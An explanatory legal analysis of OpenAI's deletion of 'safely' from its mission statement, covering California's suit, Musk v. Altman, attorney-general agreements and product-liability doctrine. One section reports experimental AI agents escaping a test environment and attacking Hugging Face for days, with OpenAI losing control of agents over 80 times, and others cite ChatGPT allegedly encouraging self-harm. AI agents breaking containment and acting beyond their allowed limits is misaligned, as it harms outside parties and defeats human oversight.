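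Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI litigation, counted about 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI by mid-October. It lists Pennsylvania among the states, but the complaint it links to is against Character.AI. Texas's attorney general did sue OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, CBS News reported.

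### California and the agents that escaped a test

California sued OpenAI over what it does before it releases a model. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins with the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents reached the internet and attacked the company for about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI should have kept inside its research environment. Nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI on 12 November, four days before California did.

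The people in danger here are governments, businesses and members of the public who rely on internet-connected computers, rather than ChatGPT's users. Like Suzanne Adams, they may never have dealt with OpenAI, but here OpenAI's software endangers them directly, without a user's involvement. So OpenAI can't blame a customer's illness or misuse for what its own agents did during its own test.

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, but not Altman, under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law. Attorney General Rob Bonta also had an October 2025 agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring, but the two laws he invokes apply to any business.

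The UCL claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about its research. The state says the company told customers and the public that it:

- monitored its models closely while testing them
- tested them in secure environments that they could not break out of
- kept experiments under strict control and constant oversight
- applied appropriate safeguards throughout development

California calls these assurances misleading. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted protections when experimenting with models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. A private plaintiff can sue under the UCL only after losing money or property, and must usually have relied on the misleading statement. The attorney general doesn't have to show loss or reliance, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

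These statements suit a deception case much better than the mission does, because OpenAI's own records should show whether it monitored a test. The harder question is whom the statements misled and how it mattered to them. A business that buys OpenAI's services might care a great deal about how the company contains its experiments, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has probably never thought about it.

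Public nuisance fills that gap because it doesn't depend on whether anyone believed a safety claim. In California, a public nuisance is a condition that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. Courts have traditionally applied the law to problems such as pollution, and the usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that the attack injured a particular person, or wait for a worse attack.

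California does have to show a danger that still needs removing. OpenAI's natural defence is that it has repaired its testing since July. California answers that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since then, including one on OpenAI's own systems, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret. California also complains that OpenAI refused to give details of the incidents, so the state may not yet know how many put outsiders at risk.

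California's case is closer to the original subject of OpenAI's mission than any of the suits over chatbot conversations. The Charter's safety language fits agents that escape from a laboratory much better than it fits a flattering chatbot. But in the introduction to their complaint, California's lawyers cite OpenAI's specific assurances about monitoring and containment as the basis for accusing it of misleading the public. They do use the word "safely" in paragraph 8, where they write that AI companies must develop their models safely "like any business". On that view, OpenAI has a legal duty to the public to test its models safely, whatever it writes in its mission statement.

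OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times. California says OpenAI has also said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. This could help OpenAI rebut an accusation that it knowingly let the attack continue. But it will struggle to defend the assurance that it was watching its agents if it didn't know for days what hundreds of them were doing.

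## Who can enforce OpenAI's mission: Musk v. OpenAI and the attorneys general

As California's attorney general, Rob Bonta supervises charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit. That gives him a power over OpenAI that he lacks over most software companies and that he did not use in his November suit. Charity law requires directors to pursue their charity's mission.

Very few people can enforce OpenAI's mission. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated about $38 million to it, tried and lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in a much stronger position, which they used in October 2025 to obtain safety commitments from OpenAI. People injured by ChatGPT can sue over their injuries but can't enforce the mission.

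### The document that fixes the purpose

A charity's assets must serve its stated purpose, and its directors look after them much as trustees look after a trust. The beneficiaries are usually too numerous to sue, so the attorney general acts for them. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the people who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and left it to the attorney general to protect the beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). That includes every ChatGPT user, but letting users sue on that basis would let everyone sue.

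The purpose comes from the certificate of incorporation, the founding document a corporation files with its state. Directors need a formal amendment to change it. A charity only describes its purpose to the IRS on Form 990, and it can reword that description from one year to the next, as OpenAI did.

OpenAI attached its first certificate, dated 8 December 2015, to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that it filed with California's charity regulator. The certificate, which is binding, gives OpenAI's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". It does not mention safety. On the form itself, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", the phrase it was also using in its tax returns.

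OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020 and later copied the new purpose, a short sentence, into its tax return. *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes that sentence. The letter came from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees against OpenAI's later restructuring. An OpenAI affiliate used stronger language in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023).

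| Document | Purpose or mission | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's certificate, December 2015 | To fund AI technology that "will benefit the public" | None |
| Nonprofit's amended certificate, April 2020 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None in the mission sentence |
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | To advance the nonprofit's mission, which takes precedence over profit | Describes the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed |
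| OpenAI Group's certificate, October 2025 | The same mission as the nonprofit's | Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues |

The nonprofit's legal mission had lacked the word "safely" for five years before the word disappeared from the tax return, so the deletion changed how the return described the mission but not the nonprofit's duty.

The old tax returns could still matter if a court had to decide what "benefits all of humanity" requires. Not For Private Gain explains that courts in both states read a certificate much like a contract. Delaware judges look at outside evidence only if the text is ambiguous, while California judges are more willing to consider it. An attorney general could cite the returns for 2022 and 2023 to show that OpenAI itself understood the benefit to include safety. OpenAI could cite the 2024 return in reply, but it rewrote that description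 in late 2025, so the return is weak evidence of what a 2020 certificate meant.

### What Musk asked the court to enforce

Musk sued in August 2024, in a case formally called *Musk v. Altman*. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that OpenAI had accepted his donations on certain conditions, then broke those conditions by turning itself into a business. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) and accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

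Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal court in Oakland, sent most of the case to trial on 15 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), she thought the evidence was unclear but left it for a jury to weigh. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

OpenAI argued that Musk could not enforce those terms because he had donated through an intermediary. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, writing that such a rule would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". On fraud, she cited a private 2017 note by Greg Brockman, another co-founder, about telling Musk that OpenAI was committed to the nonprofit. If it became a for-profit "b-corp" three months later, Brockman wrote, "then it was a lie". She also let a jury decide whether Microsoft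 had knowingly helped, but rejected the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because Musk had nothing close to a contract with it.

The ruling helps donors, but it would do little for the families suing over ChatGPT. Musk's right to sue came from the conditions he said he had placed on his gifts. Adam Raine subscribed to a service and set no conditions on how OpenAI would use the money. Neither of Musk's conditions concerned safety, so he could have won without showing that OpenAI's mission requires it to make a safe product.

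### A verdict about the calendar

Two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, remained at the end of the three-week trial. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing both. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors took less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the verdict form.

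The parties disputed when the three years began. Musk wanted to count from his later discovery of the alleged wrongdoing, but the jury found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims as untimely, Fortune (2026) reports.

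No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, or even whether Musk's gifts created one. The jury also did not need to consider whether Microsoft helped in any breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). OpenAI won without the jury judging how it has treated its mission.

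The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested the appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a finding about what someone knew and when. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would probably get only another chance to argue the merits.

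A second trial might still reveal little about safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. That was sensible in a dispute over a donor's conditions, but as a result, three weeks of evidence about the mission mostly concerned money and control.

Musk also complained that Gonzalez Rogers had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep quiet for a few years, which is an overstatement. The deadline ended one donor's case, and the attorneys general were not parties to it. California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. But the verdict shows how weak private enforcement can be, as the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues. Musk had enormous resources,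 a large donation and a personal grievance, yet his case ended without an answer to his main question.

### The agreements of October 2025

The attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because they could have gone to court to stop its planned restructuring. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after pressure from both attorneys general.

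The attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board in early September 2025, ten days after the Raines sued. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable", wrote that ensuring AI's safe deployment "is mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission", and promised to enforce it (MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025)). No one else with power over the mission has linked it to the deaths as clearly, and the attorneys general's argument did not depend on the word "safely" being in the certificate.

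Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) dated 27 October. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the restructuring, in return for many of the same commitments. The nonprofit kept the mission in its certificate, and the new company had to adopt the same one. The company also had to publish the Charter, including its safety commitments.

Two of the terms give the nonprofit and its mission authority over safety. Under the first, the Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit's board. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

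The second is a rule in the company's certificate that directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. In other matters they can weigh profit against the mission.

OpenAI also promised to keep taking measures "to mitigate risks to teens and others". This commitment is the closest to the families' complaints, but it is also the vaguest. OpenAI could probably satisfy it with modest parental controls, and there is no minimum standard for judging them.

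If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Bonta can take the company to the San Francisco Superior Court, which is also handling the coordinated ChatGPT cases. The families in those cases can't enforce the agreement. Its only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, and they agreed that its terms would not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

Ebrahim questioned whether Bonta knew that the mission statement no longer mentioned safety. Bonta may well not have known, because Altman signed the tax return three weeks after the date on the memorandum. But OpenAI had little reason to tell him. It must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit approves a change to the mission in the company's certificate, and the new sentence in the tax return matched the mission Bonta had just agreed to preserve.

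### Whether the boards can be held to safety

Ebrahim argued that because neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". He acknowledged the committee's powers and the rule that directors consider only the mission, so his conclusion depends on whether those provisions make up for the lack of an explicit mention of safety.

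They do so in part. A director who votes to release a risky model because investors want the revenue breaks the rule, however the mission is worded. Jennings also described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, and her office called it a "public safety mission". OpenAI would have trouble arguing to Jennings, who enforces the mission in Delaware, that safety isn't part of it, especially since it accepted her conditions on that understanding.

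But the rule restricts directors' reasons and does not set a safety standard for products. Suppose the board approves a chatbot that helps hundreds of millions of people and worsens the delusions of a few thousand. The directors could say in good faith that they thought only of humanity and judged the benefit larger than the harm. That would be a little harder to say if the mission were to benefit humanity "safely", but a judge would still have to decide how many injuries are too many without guidance from the mission.

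An explanation of what "safely" means would help more than the word alone. Before the restructuring was complete, an article in Tech Policy Press proposed that the company's certificate explain what it means to ensure that AGI is safe. The certificate as adopted has no such explanation. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security issues" either, according to a September update by Not For Private Gain (2026). Much of the rule's value to ChatGPT's users depends on whether that term covers every decision about how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager or only catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

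Ebrahim's other objection, about overlapping boards, is stronger. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 it would appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. It had not named one by September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards.

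However, he seems to overstate the loss when he infers from the nonprofit's 26% stake that it lost nearly three-quarters of its control. Special shares give the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that other stockholders can remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the board in any year. If the nonprofit keeps its stake and votes against a removal, the other stockholders would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares to pass it.

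Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial is some evidence that the committee uses its power. He said it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. Without knowing which models were delayed or why, it is hard to tell whether the committee was worried about vulnerable users, hackers or something else.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence on the other side. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The group rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. The suspicion is reasonable, but the group opposed the restructuring and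 has no evidence of what the directors considered. The directors may not have known about the test, in which case they followed the rule and it did not prevent the attack.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be less significant than it seems. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can stop a product launch. By September 2026 there was no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to support that committee, whose members all work part-time.

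The case of GPT-4o suggests that even a strong formal duty may not change much. When OpenAI released the model in May 2024, the nonprofit still controlled the business directly and had to put its mission before profit in every decision. The present rule covers only safety. If Altman did cut testing short to beat Google, as the families allege, he did so under the stricter rule, and neither attorney general took OpenAI to court over it. Ebrahim is right that the boards are hard to hold to account, but the main reason seems to be that few people can see or challenge their decisions.

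### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The people affected include ChatGPT users, and the named public benefit is OpenAI's mission.

The statute does not let an injured user sue directors for ignoring that balance. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person is affected by the company's conduct or has an interest in its public benefit. Directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest also satisfy the balancing duty, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve the decision.

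Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. At the $852 billion valuation reported in May 2026, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and the nonprofit could each meet the threshold, but almost no ordinary investor could. Stockholders would also be more likely to complain that directors had spent too much on safety than too little, as Not For Private Gain warned before the restructuring.

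Stockholders may also be able to sue under the separate rule on safety. That rule bars directors from balancing interests at all, so a smaller investor could argue that breaking it violates the certificate and that the 2% threshold doesn't apply. That argument appears to be untested.

The attorneys general have to act less directly, through their authority over charities. That authority covers the nonprofit's directors, who appoint the company's directors. If the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or the nonprofit kept directors who were undermining the mission, Bonta or Jennings could act against the nonprofit. They can also enforce the October commitments as written, including a yearly public report on progress towards the mission. Ebrahim attributed the yearly report to public benefit law in general, but Delaware requires only a report to stockholders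 every two years.

Members of the public can ask an attorney general to act. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), a coalition asked Bonta to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. He chose to negotiate, and the petitioners could not make him do otherwise.

OpenAI's planned stock market listing would widen the group of possible plaintiffs. In a listed company, stockholders with shares worth $2 million can sue over how the company balances their financial interests with its mission, even if they own far less than 2% of it. A wealthy family could in principle buy enough shares to sue, but if it sued on the company's behalf, as stockholders usually do in such cases, any damages would go to OpenAI.

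## How the mission wording could be used in a product-safety trial

A plaintiff's lawyer could offer as evidence OpenAI's old promise to "responsibly deploy safe AI technology", or OpenAI's later deletion of it. A judge is more likely to admit the old promise, but it would add little to a case about GPT-4o. The deletion came too late to explain how OpenAI designed that model, and a judge would have good reason to exclude it.

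No lawyer or legal scholar appears to have published an analysis of the wording as trial evidence. Ebrahim, who has written the most about it, is a professor of management and focuses on holding boards to account. Gioino mentioned the lawsuits alongside the deletion but quoted no lawyer on the connection. Any analysis therefore has to rely on general California rules, which courts developed in cases about police cars, golf equipment and exploding fuel tanks.

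### A company's own rules as evidence of care

Jurors in a negligence case may consider a company's own safety rules, but those rules don't set the legal standard. The leading case is *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1968. A police officer driving to a suspected bank robbery went through what several witnesses said was a red light and hit Arthur Dillenbeck's car, fatally injuring him. Dillenbeck's wife and son wanted the jury to see police training bulletins, including an instruction to slow to about 15 miles an hour when crossing a blind intersection against the signal. Witnesses for the family put the officer's speed at 40 to 60. The trial judge excluded the bulletins, the jury found for the city by ten votes to two, and the Supreme Court reversed.

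The justices reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgement about what precautions are practical, so it helps jurors who would otherwise have only the vague idea of "due care" to apply. The employer can still argue that it wrote the rule out of excessive caution, or that the rule didn't suit the circumstances.

OpenAI's old mission statement would probably not qualify as such a rule. In *Dillenbeck*, the justices asked whether a directive gives "a specific indication" of how the employer balanced efficiency against safety. They added in a footnote that a rule too general to do more than restate the duty of care has no value as evidence. "Responsibly deploy safe AI technology" comes very close to merely restating that duty. A plaintiff's best argument is that the phrase is about deployment, the stage at which OpenAI allegedly reduced GPT-4o's safety review to a week.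 But jurors already know that a careful company tests a product before releasing it, and the phrase doesn't help them decide how much testing is enough.

The families have much better rules to offer. The February 2025 Model Spec's instruction that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm" is about as specific as the 15-mile limit. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family's lawyers also cite the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. They say it required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified experts and outside auditors, and that employees were "dismayed" when the company treated it as an afterthought. The framework is less useful here because it focuses on catastrophes, but jurors could still compare its requirements with what the company did.

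Jurors may also treat an employee's breach of a safety rule as evidence of carelessness, whatever the rule requires. This part of *Dillenbeck* fits the allegation that people at OpenAI skipped required steps in the launch. It fits the Model Spec less well, because ChatGPT isn't an employee and can't be careless.

OpenAI might object that companies will stop writing safety rules if plaintiffs can use them in court. The justices considered that objection in 1968 and found it unconvincing, because good rules prevent accidents and so reduce what an employer pays overall.

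### Whether a promise of safety creates a duty

A negligence claim also requires a duty of care. The families who say ChatGPT itself caused harm have a fairly conventional argument that OpenAI owed its users care in designing the product. A promise would matter more where the complaint is that OpenAI failed to help someone, or where the victim never used ChatGPT.

Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, people who have no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* explains that California follows section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. The defendant must have taken on a service that it should have recognised as necessary to protect other people, then performed it carelessly and caused physical harm. The plaintiff must also show that the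 carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over someone else's duty to the victim, or that someone relied on the service.

A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI undertook to protect the public when it promised to deploy AI responsibly. OpenAI would answer that announcing a goal is not performing a service, and the California Supreme Court has been fairly reluctant to impose liability on this theory even when defendants did real work. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with breast implants sued Dow Chemical over its research into the toxicity of silicone and lost. In *Paz v. State of California*, a motorcyclist was hurt at an intersection where contractors had not yet finished installing traffic signals. He lost because the delay had left the intersection no more dangerous than before.

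Uber's case is closer to OpenAI's. In *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber* (2022), three women sued the company after men posing as its drivers abducted and assaulted them. They alleged that Uber had concealed earlier assaults of this kind while advertising its rides as safe for women. The state Court of Appeal found that Uber owed them no duty. According to the Ninth Circuit (2024), the court reasoned that Uber had not created the danger, because such violence was not a "necessary component" of its business. Goldman's *Uber Isn’t Liable for Rapes Committed By Fake Drivers* quotes a passage in which the judges contrasted Uber with the radio station in *Weirum*, whose contest had encouraged reckless driving.

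Uber's safety advertising did not make it responsible for protecting those women, and a sentence in a tax return is a much weaker promise than an advertisement. The ChatGPT families can distinguish their case from Uber's because OpenAI's own product allegedly encouraged the harm. That is a good argument that OpenAI had a duty, but it doesn't rely on the mission statement.

Specific assurances are more promising for plaintiffs. What ChatGPT allegedly told Joshua Enneking about the police sounds much more like a service someone might rely on, although OpenAI would deny that something its chatbot made up can bind the company.

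### Design defect is a test of the product

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out the state's two tests for a design defect and focused jurors on the condition of the product, not the reasonableness of the manufacturer's conduct. Under the risk-benefit test, whether GPT-4o's design was defective depends on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, regardless of whether people at OpenAI believed in the old mission or were cynical about safety. The old wording and the deletion of "safely" have no real bearing on that comparison.

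The mission wording could matter more under the consumer-expectation test, because a company's claims can affect how safe people expect its product to be. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had spent years presenting itself as unusually safety-minded and that people trusted ChatGPT as a result. The test concerns ordinary consumers, so the Raines would not have to show that Adam had read any particular statement. They would still have to show that the message had reached the public, so the marketing of GPT-4o's safeguards would be more useful evidence than the mission wording in a tax return.

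The argument could also work against later plaintiffs. If the word "safely" raised consumers' expectations, removing it presumably lowered them, and OpenAI could cite the deletion in its defence against anyone injured afterwards.

Safety claims may be more useful against a defence based on warnings. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court accepted that a drug company could be liable despite its printed warnings if it had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors disregarded them. The families could make a similar argument about ChatGPT's advertising if OpenAI relies on the cautions in its terms of use. They would again need evidence of promotion that users saw.

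### "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player"

Plaintiffs in California have used a product's safety slogan to win a case. *Hauter v. Zogarts*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1975, concerned the Golfing Gizmo, a training device that a mother had bought for her 13-year-old son, Fred. It was a golf ball on a long cord, tied to an elastic line between two pegs. The words "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player" appeared on the carton and in the instructions. Fred had used it about a dozen times when, on an ordinary swing, the ball looped around his club and hit him on the head, causing brain damage.

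The jury unanimously found for the sellers. The trial judge overrode the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed that the family was entitled to win on all its claims: misrepresentation, breach of warranty and defective design.

The main dispute over the slogan was whether it stated a fact. Sellers may generally exaggerate a product's merits, which lawyers call puffing. The justices decided that the words on the carton described an important characteristic of the product. They cited similar rulings about a vaporiser sold as "practically foolproof" and a cosmetic sold as "safe". They thought the catalogue's claim that a few hours of practice would have the buyer "challenging Jack Nicklaus" looked more like puffing. The sellers said they had meant the device was safe only for someone who hit the ball properly, but the court judged the slogan by what a consumer would reasonably believe.

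A ChatGPT plaintiff could use *Hauter* to argue that a sweeping promise can be more than sales talk. "Safe AI technology" is hardly vaguer than "completely safe". But the golf slogan described the product being sold, while OpenAI wrote in its returns for 2021 to 2023 that its *goal* was to develop and deploy safe AI, which is not a claim to have achieved it. A promise can still be fraudulent if the person making it never meant to keep it. The plaintiff would then have to prove that OpenAI had no intention of deploying AI safely when it signed the form, which is much harder to prove than a bad launch decision.

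Reliance is a greater obstacle. Fred Hauter testified that he had noticed "something on the cover dealing with the safety of the item". The Raines would need similar testimony that they or Adam had seen OpenAI's mission statement and trusted ChatGPT because of it. Someone in one of these families may have read OpenAI's website, where the company calls safety "core to our mission". The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026) quotes that sentence as marketing. It is very unlikely that any of them had read OpenAI's Form 990.

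A warranty claim is a doubtful way around this problem. Under California's Commercial Code, a seller's statement about goods can become an enforceable promise if it is "part of the basis of the bargain", and *Hauter* left open whether the buyer must have relied on it. But OpenAI would say it supplies a service, and the mission statement doesn't describe anything a subscriber buys. The Raines' seven claims do not include one for breach of warranty.

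The court also found the Gizmo defective without relying on the slogan. Beginners rarely hit a ball cleanly, and the device was most dangerous when they used it, so the family would have won even without the slogan. A family that can prove GPT-4o was defective doesn't need the mission statement either.

### Whose money, and what did they read?

The Unfair Competition Law's reliance requirement is slightly easier to meet. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs who sue over deceptive advertising must have relied on it, but that someone exposed to a long campaign need not identify the particular advertisement. An annual tax filing would not count as such a campaign, though years of statements about ChatGPT's safeguards might.

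The Raines will have to be more specific even about the marketing. In their UCL claim, they allege that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive parents "who would rely on safety representations", but they don't identify a statement that they or Adam read before he subscribed.

A federal judge has objected to a similar gap between a company's safety claims and its practices. Passengers who say Uber drivers assaulted them accused the company of fraud over its safety advertising. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 17* (2024) quotes many of the slogans, including "safest rides on the road" and "At Uber, Safety Never Stops". The passengers say Uber also charged a "Safe Ride Fee" that it never set aside for safety. They say it paid more than $50 million to settle earlier suits over such claims, then made less aggressive claims. That change is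 the nearest parallel to OpenAI's deletion of "safely", though Uber changed advertisements that customers had seen.

Judge Charles Breyer noticed that the passengers' shared complaint didn't state which marketing each of them had seen or relied on. Their lawyers replied that individual facts could wait, but he checked a sample of the individual complaints, found the same gap, and saw little sense in waiting. Advocate Magazine's *Liability in TNC (Uber/Lyft) sexual-assault cases* reports that he doubted the fraud, misrepresentation and product-liability theories but let the passengers amend them. The judge in the parallel state cases had ruled those theories out entirely.

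OpenAI will probably raise the same objection to the shared text in the ChatGPT complaints, since the phrase "core safety mission" doesn't show that anyone who was harmed had heard of the mission.

### Punitive damages and the people in charge

The mission statement fits best in a claim for punitive damages, which depends largely on the state of mind of a company's leaders. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code requires that an officer, director or managing agent of a corporate defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud, or authorised or ratified (knowingly approved) such conduct by others. The families accuse Altman personally of overruling safety staff, and proving this would do much to meet the requirement.

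*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) illustrates the kind of evidence that persuades courts. A 13-year-old boy suffered severe burns when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire after a collision. Jurors learned that Ford's managers had seen crash tests showing the danger and had decided against inexpensive repairs. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. Evidence that the managers knew of a particular danger and chose to accept it proved the case, and Ford's general philosophy of safety was irrelevant.

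In a ChatGPT case, the plaintiffs' best argument would be that OpenAI wrote "safely" into its mission because it knew AI could hurt people, so its leaders can't plead ignorance of the risk. OpenAI would reply that knowing AI can be dangerous is very different from knowing that GPT-4o would encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Jurors might also see a long-standing commitment to safety as a sign of good intentions, which makes the old wording risky for the plaintiffs, who have to prove malice.

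The hearsay rules give the families some control over which of OpenAI's statements about safety the jury sees. The families can offer OpenAI's statements against it, but OpenAI can't as easily offer its own statements to prove that it cared about safety, though it could try an exception for statements about a person's state of mind. If the families show the jury the mission statement, however, a judge would be more inclined to let OpenAI respond with the Charter, its safety committee and everything else it has written about safety.

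Altman's own remarks are more useful because they concern how OpenAI releases products and come from the person the families accuse. On 11 April 2025, the day Adam died, Altman told a TED conference that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world" and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The Raines quote this in their complaint. A juror could take it to mean that OpenAI expected to learn about ChatGPT's dangers from its users. OpenAI can respond that every software company learns from its users and that Altman was describing a cautious alternative to releasing a much more powerful system all at once.

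*Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) quotes Altman's response to Jan Leike's criticism that safety had taken a backseat: "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". This is an officer acknowledging that the company's safety work was incomplete. The complaint then says Altman rushed GPT-4o to market instead of keeping his word, but Leike made his criticism after the launch. The remark can help show what Altman knew while Alice Carrier was using GPT-4o in 2025, but not what he knew when he set the launch date.

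Deleting "safely" seems to be weak evidence of ratification, because a sentence about AGI doesn't express approval of anything GPT-4o wrote to Adam Raine. A lawyer might still argue the point, since Altman signed the shorter mission statement after families had accused his company of causing several deaths. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to minors after their lawsuit is a more plausible basis, because it concerns the same product and the same danger.

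The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that jurors may not award them for misconduct unrelated to the plaintiff's injury. OpenAI did not injure Adam by rewording its mission statement in a tax return in November 2025, so a judge would have to stop jurors from punishing the company for it.

### Getting the tax return before a jury

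Evidence is relevant in California if it has any tendency to prove a disputed fact that matters to the case. The old wording could meet that low standard in a trial over punitive damages because it offers some evidence that OpenAI's leaders had AI's dangers in mind.

The return is an out-of-court statement, so it would normally be hearsay if a lawyer offered it to prove that its contents were true. Section 1220 of the Evidence Code removes that objection when the statement is used against the party that made it. The Supreme Court relied on the same section in *Dillenbeck* to admit the police bulletins. But the nonprofit files Form 990, and the companies that built and sold GPT-4o are separate defendants. To use the return against those companies, the families would have to show that the nonprofit had authority to speak for the companies. They might well succeed, because the nonprofit controlled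 the whole group. Otherwise, the judge could tell jurors to consider the return only against the nonprofit. Altman signed the form, which gives the families an argument for using it against him too.

Under section 352, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if jurors are likely to react to it emotionally or give it more weight than it deserves, not merely because it hurts the other side. The deletion carries that risk because "they took out the word 'safely'" is easy to remember and sounds like a confession.

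OpenAI would be entitled to respond, probably by calling witnesses to explain how it prepares its tax returns, why the Charter has used the short sentence since 2018, and how the nonprofit adopted that sentence as its legal purpose in 2020. The families would answer by pointing to the restructuring and the clause about financial return. Jurors deciding why a teenager died could spend days on charity law. *Musk v. Altman* took three weeks, mostly on the mission, and ended without a finding on whether OpenAI had kept to it. A judge who wanted to avoid a repeat could exclude evidence of the deletion under section 352 with little risk of reversal.

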